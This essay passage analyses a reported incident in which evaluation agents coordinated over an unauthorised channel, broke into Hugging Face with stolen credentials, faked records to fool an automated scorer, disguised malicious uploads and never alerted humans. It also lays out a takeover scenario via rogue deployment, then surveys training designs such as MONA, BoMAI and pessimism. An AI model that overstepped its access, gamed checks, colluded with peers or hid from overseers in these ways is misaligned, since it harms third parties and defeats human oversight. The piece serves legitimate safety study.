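The evaluations measured the agents without training them, so passing would have earned the agents nothing beyond the pass itself. They may have kept acting as they had learned to in training, which Mallen described as one possibility for reward-seekers after deployment.

The incident doesn't settle whether these agents would pass Turner's test for a reward optimiser. Most of them had tasks they couldn't complete, so they never had to choose between the task and the reward. An agent that would have preferred an honest solution, had there been one, could have acted the same way.

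### What they wrote about right and wrong

The agents didn't mistake the attack for part of their assignment. Wijk and colleagues had between 10 and 30 transcripts checked for this and found that agents often described their own or others' actions as unintended. They saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was allowed. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

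Ethical doubts sometimes changed what an agent did. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the group for permission to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the third agent dropped the idea. Objecting to a polite email during a large break-in is odd, but it suggests that some of the agents' training in how to treat people still had an effect.

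Such cases were rare. Of the 533 agents that had been on the channel for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, although some may have done so only briefly.

Approval from another agent could also remove an agent's doubts about an action. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after writing that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, even though the other agent had no authority to give it.

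No agent in the transcripts told a human what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. A few raised problems on the message channel instead, as though the other agents were in charge.

This is discouraging for anyone who expects AI systems to expose each other, but it isn't a direct test of Carlsmith's prediction about agents rewarded for informing on others, because OpenAI had offered these agents no reward for reporting. The incident does count against the hope that separate scores would be enough to keep agents from cooperating, since these agents had separate scores and still treated one another as colleagues.

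### Helping at their own expense

Agents facing the same obstacle can all gain if one of them finds a way around it, so even selfish agents might share what they know. But they would also be tempted to let others do the work. Wijk and colleagues saw little of this. Agents usually joined one of the projects without thinking much about whether it would help with their own task.

Some agents took risks for the others. Experiments on the scoring process could sometimes end an agent's run or make its task unsolvable, and the results would be useful only to agents that were still running. Coordinators sent recruiters to find volunteers with little time left, and the recruiters sometimes pressured them. One agent promised to take part but then asked for a two-hour delay. Another told it that the information "saves hundreds" and urged it to keep its word. The first agent appears to have eventually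 run the experiment, citing fairness and the benefit to the rest.

How much of a sacrifice this was depends on what the volunteers had to lose. Many believed they were poisoned and would fail anyway. One agent with much of its time left reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

A simple invented model shows how little concern for others such a decision requires. Suppose that an agent thinks it has a chance $s$ of passing and that an experiment would reduce this to zero. The experiment would raise the chance of passing by $g$ for each of $n$ other agents. If the agent values another's pass at $w$ times its own, it gains by volunteering when

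$$w \times n \times g > s$$

Suppose $n$ is 300 and $g$ is 1%, so the experiment produces three extra passes on average. An agent with a 30% chance of passing volunteers only if it values another agent's pass at more than a tenth of its own. A poisoned agent that thinks it has a 1% chance volunteers if it values another agent's pass at more than about a three-hundredth of its own. A purely selfish agent, with $w = 0$, never gains by volunteering.

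Most of the sacrifices are therefore evidence against pure selfishness, but not for strong altruism. One agent that still had a real chance of passing was more careful. It had proposed one of these types of experiment and planned to run a more ambitious version just before submitting its answer. It backed out at the last moment because it judged that the risk to its own task was more than 10% and that the group already had good evidence.

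In the interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra says that a few agents also joined the channel and helped even though their own tasks were solvable. One of them solved its task honestly, then used its answer to confirm that the group's method for producing flags worked. This probably took little effort, but the agent had nothing to gain from it.

A selfish reward-seeker as Carlsmith and Mallen describe it wouldn't behave like this unless it expected something in return. Wijk and colleagues found a few trades in which one agent offered another the same help in return, but agents mostly helped without asking for anything, so they didn't face Mallen's problem of whether to trust a promise.

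Cooperation also let projects outlast the agents working on them. The agent that started the main message channel handed its notes to another agent that had the same task and much more time. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material left from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. An agent may stop caring about its score when its own run ends, but that is less reassuring if it is willing to do part of a job that later agents can finish.

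### Deceiving the scorer or deceiving people

Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. At least 96 of the transcripts contain falsified entries, all of which appeared to be small tests. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated reason for altering records was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

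The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, usually because one was blocking their next step. They rarely wrote about hiding from humans. The clearest examples were the harmless-sounding descriptions they attached to malicious material on Hugging Face. They also made no apparent effort to disguise their plans in their written reasoning.

A schemer with long-term aims would probably not have risked exposure over a single test, because its main concern would have been the people who could retrain it or shut it down. The agents look more like short-sighted reward-seekers, which should misbehave early enough for people to notice.

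People were slow to notice, however. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message channel. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know the channel existed, or didn't understand the messages. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, but that monitoring wasn't running on these tests. A false record can also mislead a human investigator, even if the agent wrote it for a program to read.

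### Cotra's assessment

Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and were trying to steal answers. After the investigation, she wrote in a personal essay that, compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

This is Cotra's comparison of how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their aims were, and how much they deceived. It isn't a probability. In a typical case from early 2026, one agent edited a test or opened a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents ran research projects that continued after individual agents had stopped.

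She thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a "rogue deployment", a hidden group of copies that keeps running inside an AI company without its permission. She expected the leading agents to be capable of this in about six months, or early 2027. The group could then recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to AI, until the group effectively controlled the company and the development of later models. If governments and armies had also come to depend on those models, the group could seize power by force. Her six-month estimate applies only to setting up the rogue deployment.

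The route is similar to the one in Cotra's 2022 essay. She now adds evidence that copies will organise themselves without anyone telling them to, which she had largely assumed in her story about Alex.

Her comparison is weakest on the agents' aims. They were trying to pass a test that would end within days, and nothing they wrote suggests that they aimed to control OpenAI afterwards. To maintain a hidden deployment for months, agents would need an aim that lasted that long. Even a larger, better-organised version of the July group might have dispersed once its agents had passed the test. But some agents had already begun collecting access and credentials for general use by the "collective", with no clear link to their own tasks. Mallen had warned that a more ambitious goal could spread between copies in roughly this way.

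Cotra also points out that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid human attention, and could probably have hidden much better if they had been. She worries that future groups of agents will try harder to hide, or that companies will remove the visible signs without removing the cause, so there may never be another warning this clear.

### Did training teach them to cooperate?

A less alarming explanation is that the agents were simply pushing very hard at their tasks. An early description quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten called the incident a case of an AI "pursuing task-success-based goals in unintended ways". The essay *How on earth did OpenAI train a model* similarly argues that the agents seemed certain they were graded only on whether they achieved the goal, even when the goal was clearly impossible. This explanation makes only the agents' motives less alarming, since Hugging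 Face suffered the same break-in either way.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, unusual persistence and messages from other agents. Its data partly support this account. Agents that had longer to reason were more likely to use the message channel. In later tests, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when OpenAI ran them with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

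But the individual factors aren't unusual, even if the exact combination may have been. OpenAI deliberately made the model persistent and cooperative, and the company admits that it can't ensure every training task is solvable. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of agents at other companies improvising message channels.

The cooperation may have come from training. OpenAI trains some agents to divide up a task and talk to each other through an approved tool. When it reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal model, it found that agents without this tool were communicating in other ways. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Some of this behaviour earned reward, so training strengthened it. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* describes a feedback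 loop in which OpenAI trained its models while they had access to an active message channel.

General teamwork still doesn't explain why an agent would give up its own score. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* suggests that OpenAI trained groups of agents on a shared reward. If each of five agents receives the sum of all five scores, an agent that gives up its own point so that two others can score raises everyone's reward by one, including its own. Training would reinforce such sacrifices, and agents might keep making them in tests where they no longer share a reward. OpenAI has used shared rewards in earlier research on game-playing agents, but its accounts of the incident confirm only that it trains agents to work together, so it is a guess that it used them here.

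One reader of that post proposed that the agents had instead learned to follow whatever instructions they found around them, as ants follow scent trails. If so, they should make sacrifices when another agent tells them to, whereas agents that learned from a shared reward should do so when the benefit to the group is large. There are examples of both. Recruiters and "GO" messages pushed some agents into risky experiments, while others volunteered unprompted, and the agent that backed out did so after weighing the group's benefit against its own risk.

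The agents might also have cooperated because they recognised each other as copies. *Liquid intelligence* considers this explanation weak but says the incident alone can't rule it out. Nearly all the agents came from one model, so there was hardly any cooperation between different models for comparison.

These explanations have different implications for whether selfish reward-seekers would cooperate. If shared rewards produced the sacrifices, the agents may have been pursuing reward as their training had taught them, and a company that never shared rewards between agents might see much less cooperation. If the agents had learned to obey messages from strangers, separate rewards would do less to prevent cooperation, because one ambitious agent could direct many others that had no ambitions of their own.

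Neither report from August could settle this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks a proper study would let outside researchers run the models involved, search the training data for similar behaviour, and test what happens when developers leave parts of that data out. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, and their agreement with the company excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's review shows that cheating and serious unauthorised communication became more common during training and sometimes earned reward. To find out whether those rewards caused the events of July, someone would have to train a similar model without them and give it the same impossible tasks.

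## Whether training can be designed so that taking control does not pay

Now that OpenAI knows about its agents' unauthorised messages, it can stop rewarding the agents for sending them. Farquhar and colleagues use the term patching for when developers notice bad behaviour and change the reward so that it no longer encourages that behaviour. Patching works only on behaviour that somebody notices, and the takeover argument is about systems whose plans people can't follow. Some researchers have therefore looked for training methods that would remove the incentive to take control even if nobody spots the plan.

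The methods target different premises of the argument. A system gains nothing from a takeover if it doesn't look far enough ahead, or if control wouldn't advance what it is trying to maximise. It won't attempt one if it never considers plans that extreme. Developers could also try to prevent a system from wanting reward at all, or give it nearly everything that control would bring.

### Shortening the horizon

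*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives a full mathematical design for the agent in the sealed room, called BoMAI, for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence". The agent prints text on a screen, and an operator in the room types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and every remaining step scores 0. The agent learns from all its past episodes, but it chooses actions only to maximise reward in the current one, and that reward is final before the agent can influence anything outside the room.

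At first, a human mentor often chooses the actions for a whole episode while the agent learns from the results. The agent defers to the mentor less often as it has less left to learn. Cohen and colleagues proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to earn far more, because people don't learn everything they could from what they observe.

Safety was harder to prove, because it depends on what the agent believes. The agent might suspect that its reward is the number that ends up in the computer's memory, and that an operator could be tricked into changing that number after leaving the room. As with the box and the camera, the agent couldn't rule this out from experience. The design therefore penalises world models that need more memory to predict an episode. A model that needs $\ell$ units starts with a weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$,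 where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. Keeping track of the outside world as well as the room should take more memory. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that needs six extra units starts with a million times less weight.

With a severe enough penalty, the agent will probably end up using only models in which the outside world can't affect its current reward. This guarantee doesn't cover the early episodes, when the agent is still learning. It also depends on the assumption about memory, for which the evidence is indirect. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard, those built for larger environments used more memory. BoMAI also couldn't run on any real computer, because it has to consider a vast number of possible worlds.

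BoMAI would still prefer a convincing answer to a correct one. Cohen and colleagues think developers could tolerate this, since they could discover the mistake and try again, perhaps by asking the agent for the best argument against its own proposal. The larger drawback is that BoMAI would be less useful because, as Cohen says in the Hear This Idea interview, any benefit has to pass through the understanding of the person in the room. At the battery company, BoMAI could suggest an experiment but couldn't book a laboratory.

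MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", gives up the sealed room and lets the agent act in the world. Training strengthens each action only according to the reward for that step, so later scores don't count. To stop the agent from becoming short-sighted in its work, an overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be in future. The reward for a step is

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

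where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer has to give this approval without seeing how the action turns out.

Suppose the battery company's managers score the system's main decision each week from 0 to 10, for ten weeks. In week one, it can run a sensible experiment, which they score 8, or move the test records to software that only it can edit, which they consider pointless and score 5. With control of the records, it could raise its scores in the other nine weeks from 8 to 10. Ordinary training without discounting favours taking over the records, because that earns a total of 95, compared with 80 for honest work. MONA favours the experiment because it compares only the week-one scores of 8 and 5, so it works even if the managers don't know what the software was for.

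The managers can still reward patience. They might give a 9 to an expensive experiment that won't produce results for a year, as long as they can see why it is worthwhile. But they mustn't change that score at the end of the quarter to match the results, because the system would then have a reason to control the results again.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, but only ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier actions. The agents in the programming and loan tasks were versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The agent in the box task was a much simpler program that acted on a small grid.

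| Task | Available hack | After ordinary training | After MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write tests that are correct but too easy | High reward, poor results on hidden tests | Lower reward, better results on hidden tests |
| Remove the nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan | Hint at the nationality in the rewritten text | Used hidden hints | Decided without nationality |
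| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera with one box, then push in both | Blocked the camera | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, the researchers made up the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the agent rarely set off the monitor but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances differently depending on the applicant's nationality. For a Welsh applicant with an income of \$61,468 and expenses of \$61,113, it wrote of "a very low debt-to-income ratio". For an otherwise identical English applicant, who was labelled for rejection in the data, it warned of very little disposable income.

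The agent may not have been trying to evade the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the agent still used hidden hints. They think the original model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code between two steps, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor caused the hiding.

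MONA's protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based their approval of each rewritten application on the decision a separate, fixed model made after reading it. The agent learned to put hints for that model in the text. Forecasts could cause the same problem even if nobody looked at the real outcome. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well an application would score, traders might notice a hidden hint and forecast a high score, and the overseer would then reward the hint.

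MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. An agent can still write the expected answers into its code or persuade the managers to approve a bad decision today. MONA does not remove long-term aims that a system acquired elsewhere, for example from imitating people. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, so they provide little evidence about how MONA would work on projects that last for months.

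Developers can also shorten the horizon after training by giving systems smaller jobs. In Redwood Research's post on fitness-seeking, Mallen contrasts one system told to "advance the frontier of AI capabilities" with many systems that each work on a small part of the problem. A system with a small job has less to gain from an ambitious plan, but the systems' work may fit together badly, as in a large bureaucracy. Continued training could undo the benefit if it scored each action by its contribution to the whole project.

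### Changing what the system maximises

Some reward tampering pays only because the system expects to be judged by whatever standard is in force later. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, propose that an agent should judge every plan by the reward function it has now. If $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at time $t$, and $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ is the reward it gives to the situation $S_t$, an ordinary agent planning at time $k$ maximises the first of these sums, while the proposed agent maximises the second:

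$$\sum_{t \ge k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t \ge k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

The only difference is that $\Theta_k$ stays fixed. Suppose the battery company's system could persuade its managers to accept batteries that last half as long. An ordinary reward-maximiser would count the higher scores it would get under the new standard. The proposed agent would evaluate those batteries by today's standard, under which they are worse. In the earlier diagrams, no path leads from the agent's present action to the standard it is using, because that standard is already in place.

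Everitt and colleagues tested this in a small game in which an agent collected diamonds for reward but could push a word to make rocks count instead. An ordinary agent soon learned to change the rule and collect rocks, which were more plentiful. The agent that judged its plans by the current rule left the rule alone, so it earned less reward but collected more diamonds.

To work this way, an agent must be able to use its reward function to evaluate situations that haven't happened. That is easy in a game but harder when a group of managers decides the reward, although a reward model trained on their judgements could stand in for them. The researchers think most agents that plan with a model of the world would be fairly easy to convert. Agents that learn directly from rewards, without such a model, may be harder to convert.

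The principle doesn't prevent tampering with the reward function's inputs, such as forging battery measurements. Everitt and colleagues have separate design principles for that problem, and argue that they can be used alongside this one.

Judging by today's standard can also give a system a reason to resist legitimate changes. If the managers plan to care more about safety and less about range next year, a system that values range as much as they do now can foresee that it will do worse by its current standard, and it might try to stop the change. Everitt and colleagues also count preventing such updates as tampering.

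Another proposal is to stop sending rewards and have the system work out people's goals from what they do, an approach researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. The system would watch the managers run the company, infer what they were trying to achieve, and pursue that.

Cohen argues in the interview that this leads back to the problem with the camera. The system could explain the managers' behaviour by supposing that they want good batteries. It could also suppose that they want records of human behaviour to appear on the machine it learns from, since everything they did had that result. A system that believed the second explanation might take over the machine to keep such records arriving. Cohen thinks a system may be more likely to dismiss this explanation from the start than the corresponding one about reward, because it is such an odd account of human motives.

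Learning goals from people's behavior is also difficult because people don't always do what they want. If the managers skip a safety check on Fridays because they are tired, a system that assumes they always act on their preferences will infer that they care less about safety on Fridays. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, derived mathematical conditions that determine which wrong assumptions of this kind the standard methods can tolerate. A system that learns goals could in principle do better than the people it watches, but only if it correctly infers what they were trying to do.

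### Keeping plans close to what people would do

The simplest way to avoid superhuman plans is to train a system only to imitate people. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be imitating people very poorly. In the interview, Cohen says that ideally, everyone would stick with imitation and ignore his other suggestions.

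Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would be dangerous anyway. According to one, predicting people well requires a part of the system that decides what to think about, and this part might seize the world's computers to achieve its goal of accurate prediction. They reply that the part's choices have only ever affected a calculation inside one computer. The simplest belief consistent with that experience is that its choices affect nothing else, so it has no reason to plan a takeover. It may know a great deal about the world, since that helps to predict people, but it would still need a separate theory of how its own choices could affect the world.

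Their argument is strongest for a system that behaves like one person working at a normal speed. No human has had a million fast copies, so human history is a weaker guide to what a million imitators could do. Imitation can also fail through incompetence. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an imitator that sees someone buying paperclips, concludes that people like to acquire them, and turns the universe into paperclips. Cohen and Hutter would reply that an advanced imitator is unlikely to make such a large mistake.

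A system that does only what people would do can't greatly outperform them, except perhaps in speed. Developers usually compromise by first training a language model to imitate human text, then improving it with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty could fail with an advanced system.

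The penalty measures how differently the two systems behave. If the imitator takes action $a$ with probability $\beta(a)$ and the new system takes it with probability $\pi(a)$, the penalty is

$$\sum_a \pi(a) \log_2 \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

If the new system always follows a plan that the imitator would follow once in a million times, its penalty is about 20 bits. It would build up about the same penalty by choosing between two options with 60–40 odds, where the imitator's odds are 50–50, on roughly 700 occasions. So a limit on the total penalty that allows many small improvements over a long period could also allow one very unusual plan.

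In a new situation, a good imitator can't predict with certainty what a person would do, so it has to give some probability to things that no person would ever do. This should apply especially to behaviour that is simple to describe, such as "get as much reward as possible". Cohen and colleagues proved that an ideal system of this kind could behave normally until something happened that it had never seen before, and then pursue nearly the maximum reward at little extra penalty. More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep occurring. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unfamiliar road conditions after training on enormous amounts of data.

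The proof concerns an ideal imitator that no computer could run. The researchers also trained a language model with this kind of penalty and found that the model exploited the imitator's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. The result supports their account of how the penalty can fail, but it doesn't show that plans for getting nearly maximum reward are simple for real models.

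Quantilisation, proposed by Jessica Taylor, lies between imitation and maximisation. The system samples many actions a person might take, keeps the highest-scoring fraction and picks one of those at random. If it keeps the top tenth, it is at most ten times as likely to take any given action as a system that only imitates people. If the imitator has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of following a disastrous plan, the quantilising system has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance. If it keeps only the top 1 in 10,000, the limit rises to 1 in 100.

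Cohen thinks a system that perfectly imitated people could safely keep as few as the best one in a trillion of its plans. If a person would follow the disastrous plan once in $10^{18}$ attempts, the system would follow it at most once in a million. But an imperfect imitator, uncertain whether a person would follow the plan, might assign that a probability of one in a million. The best one in a trillion could then consist entirely of such plans, and the system would be maximising reward with almost no restriction. The amount of improvement over people that is safe therefore depends on how well the imitator predicts what people wouldn't do.

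To fix both problems, Cohen suggests an imitator that acts only when it is confident a person might do the same, and otherwise asks for help. If it is 99.99% sure how people behave in some situation, it asks for another demonstration with the remaining 0.01% probability, rather than spreading that probability over strange alternatives. Cohen and colleagues show that this would avoid the failure in theory, but their version is also too demanding to run, so they couldn't test it.

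A pessimistic system assumes that unfamiliar plans will turn out badly, rather than asking whether a person would carry them out. Cohen and Hutter developed an idealised version in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The agent keeps several models of the world that fit its experience, and judges each action by the model that predicts the least reward.

Suppose three such models predict scores of 8, 7 and 8 for a standard battery experiment, and 10, 10 and 1 for seizing the database. An agent that averaged them would expect about 7.7 from the experiment and 7 from seizing the database, so a slightly higher prediction from one model could lead it to seize the database. A pessimistic agent uses the lowest prediction for each action, so it compares 7 with 1 and would not seize the database however high the other two predictions were.

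When every option looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act. It learns from the mentor that some actions are safe, and in time does at least as well as the mentor. Cohen expects it could do better, because watching people would let it make confident predictions about many actions those people haven't tried. The agent is more cautious when it considers more models. If it considers too few, it may have none that predict the harm a dangerous plan would do. Considering too many will make it keep asking for help with harmless plans.

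Cohen mentions a practical version of pessimism called RAMBO, which Marc Rigter and colleagues developed independently. One neural network chooses actions to get the most reward, while another models the worst world that still roughly fits the data. RAMBO worked on tasks where an agent learns from a fixed set of past records and can't experiment. This suggests that pessimism can help with ordinary learning problems, but the tests didn't involve an agent capable of taking over its own reward.

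### Keeping reward-seeking from forming

The methods so far are mostly ways to limit the consequences if a system pursues reward. Developers could also make training less likely to produce that motive. The most direct way is to improve grading, since a reward-seeker gets its advantage from graders' mistakes.

Mallen thinks better grading is necessary, but he doesn't expect training signals ever to perfectly match what developers want. If a system turns out to seek reward anyway, he thinks better grading could still help. The system may need only a few examples to learn what a new grader rewards, so a small amount of careful grading near the end of training could improve its work on safety research, though it would still be seeking reward.

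Inoculation prompting tries to make graders' mistakes less harmful. Developers permit hacking during training, so a system that hacks is still doing what they asked. In Anthropic's experiment, this reduced misbehaviour on other tasks.

The arithmetic from the coin game shows how this could work. Suppose a coding system has a drive to follow instructions and a drive to get reward, both with a strength of 1. A faulty test rewards a hack that the instructions forbid. The drives cancel out, so the system hacks half the time. After one rewarded hack, the reward drive rises to 1.5, the drive to follow instructions falls to 0.5, and the chance of another forbidden hack rises to 73%. If the instructions had permitted the hack, both drives would have favoured it, and both would have risen to about 1.12. If later instructions forbade hacking, the system would still hack only half the time.

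In this example, permission protects the drive to follow instructions but slightly strengthens the drive to get reward. Inoculation may therefore prevent a system from learning to defy its developers without preventing it from learning to want reward. Mallen suggests combining inoculation with some very carefully graded training that doesn't give permission, so that developers don't have to rely entirely on the system behaving well once the permission is gone.

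Mallen also worries that inoculation could encourage scheming. Developers use it to preserve a system's good motives while it practises hacking. A system that understands this has learned that it can do whatever training rewards and still keep its own goals, which is the ability a schemer needs. The method may also work less well when developers train a system on its real work for customers. They can't easily add permission to hack to jobs the system has already done, and repeating a job with different instructions may be impossible if the first attempt changed something in the world.

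If some reward-seeking is unavoidable, developers might be able to choose a safer form of it. Mallen and Anders Woodruff propose a "spillway" motive, named for the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers would teach the system to want a high score from them in particular, to believe what they tell it about scoring, and to be content once it has that score. Whenever the system hacked, training would then strengthen this motive instead of a worse one. Mallen acknowledges that drawing attention to hacking might make the system hack more often, and that a more coherent desire for reward could make it better at undermining people.

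### Making promises the system can believe

A system that already gets nearly all the reward it wants has little to gain from a takeover, so developers could offer it that much reward in return for good behaviour. Mallen hopes this deal would also lead to better work, since a system that mostly wants to help but also wants a high score might do better once it no longer had to worry about the score.

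The offer works only if the system believes it. Mallen proposes a section of the system's instructions in which developers never lie about how they will score the system. During training, the system would learn that this section is always accurate. Developers could later use the section to announce a new way of scoring or to promise a reward for cooperating.

Mallen thinks that lying in that section after training would not work on advanced systems, because they will probably keep learning while people use them, if only through shared notes. If one copy found out that the developers had lied, the others could stop trusting the developers' offers too.

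Deals could also help people get good work on problems with distant results. Suppose the battery company cares how its batteries perform after ten years, but its system cares only about this quarter. The company could score the system on next quarter's forecast of the ten-year results, score next quarter's system on the forecast after that, and continue until the real results arrived. This would give the short-sighted system a reason to care about a predictor of long-term success. Mallen notes that the arrangement could make the system more responsive to distant promises from outsiders, and that gaming the long-term measurements could do more harm. The arrangement would also weaken the protection MONA provides, because each new forecast would reflect what had happened since the decision.

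Mallen doesn't expect deals to work indefinitely, because a takeover could become almost certain to succeed or the system's motives could change. If the company keeps training the system on its real work, it also can't promise the same high score for everything, because it has to score good work above bad work.

Of the effort spent on these risks, Mallen allocates roughly 30% to preventing fitness-seeking through better training, 10% to making it safer if it arises, and 10% to deals, honest tests and other forms of cooperation.

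### What safety costs in capability

In *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) says that pessimism, imitation of humans and short horizons could each solve the problem, but that they "appear to unavoidably reduce the system's capability". He concludes that countries will have to coordinate to keep developers from dropping these restrictions to keep up with each other.

The experiments partly contradict the first claim. During training, MONA's programs earned less reward than those from ordinary training, but they did better on the hidden tests. The agent that judged plans by its current reward function also earned less reward but collected more diamonds. In both cases, the restriction mainly prevented the agent from getting reward it didn't deserve. A company that cared about working programs or diamonds would have been better off with the safer agent.

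These tasks suited the restricted agents, because the researchers knew what good work looked like and the agents could do it without long plans that nobody understood. The restriction would reduce performance more if people couldn't recognise the best plan as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Expert players first thought the move was a mistake and later called it brilliant. Because the rules of Go define winning exactly, an agent could safely learn the move through ordinary training. An agent trained with MONA probably couldn't, since a human overseer wouldn't have approved the move. It probably also couldn't learn to propose a battery design based on chemistry that no manager understood, but in that case nobody could be sure beforehand whether the design was brilliant or a mistake.

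Cohen's claim is therefore most convincing for the systems that worry him most, those whose plans are too good for people to judge. It doesn't mean that safe systems have to be weak. He expects a pessimistic agent to outperform humans, and BoMAI might too, but both would probably fall short of an unrestricted system on some tasks. The claim also doesn't cover every method. Anthropic already uses inoculation prompting to train Claude, so its drawbacks can't be prohibitive, although it offers a much weaker guarantee than a short horizon would.

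Even a restriction that improves the work can put a company at a disadvantage. Customers and investors often compare systems by their scores, and in the programming experiment the worse programs had the higher scores. A company that used MONA would need to show that its lower score meant better work. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because developers can still find and fix most hacks. They think it may become necessary once systems can hide their hacks or stop people from fixing them, which is also when giving up capability would hurt a company most.

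A company can recover some of that cost if its customers value reliable work. It can't charge them for most of the benefit of preventing a takeover, because that benefit goes to everyone, including its competitors' customers. This is the strongest reason to accept Cohen's conclusion about coordination, and it holds even if the loss of capability is small. An agreement would need a way to check how companies train their systems, since two systems can behave identically in tests even if only one of them was trained to look ahead.
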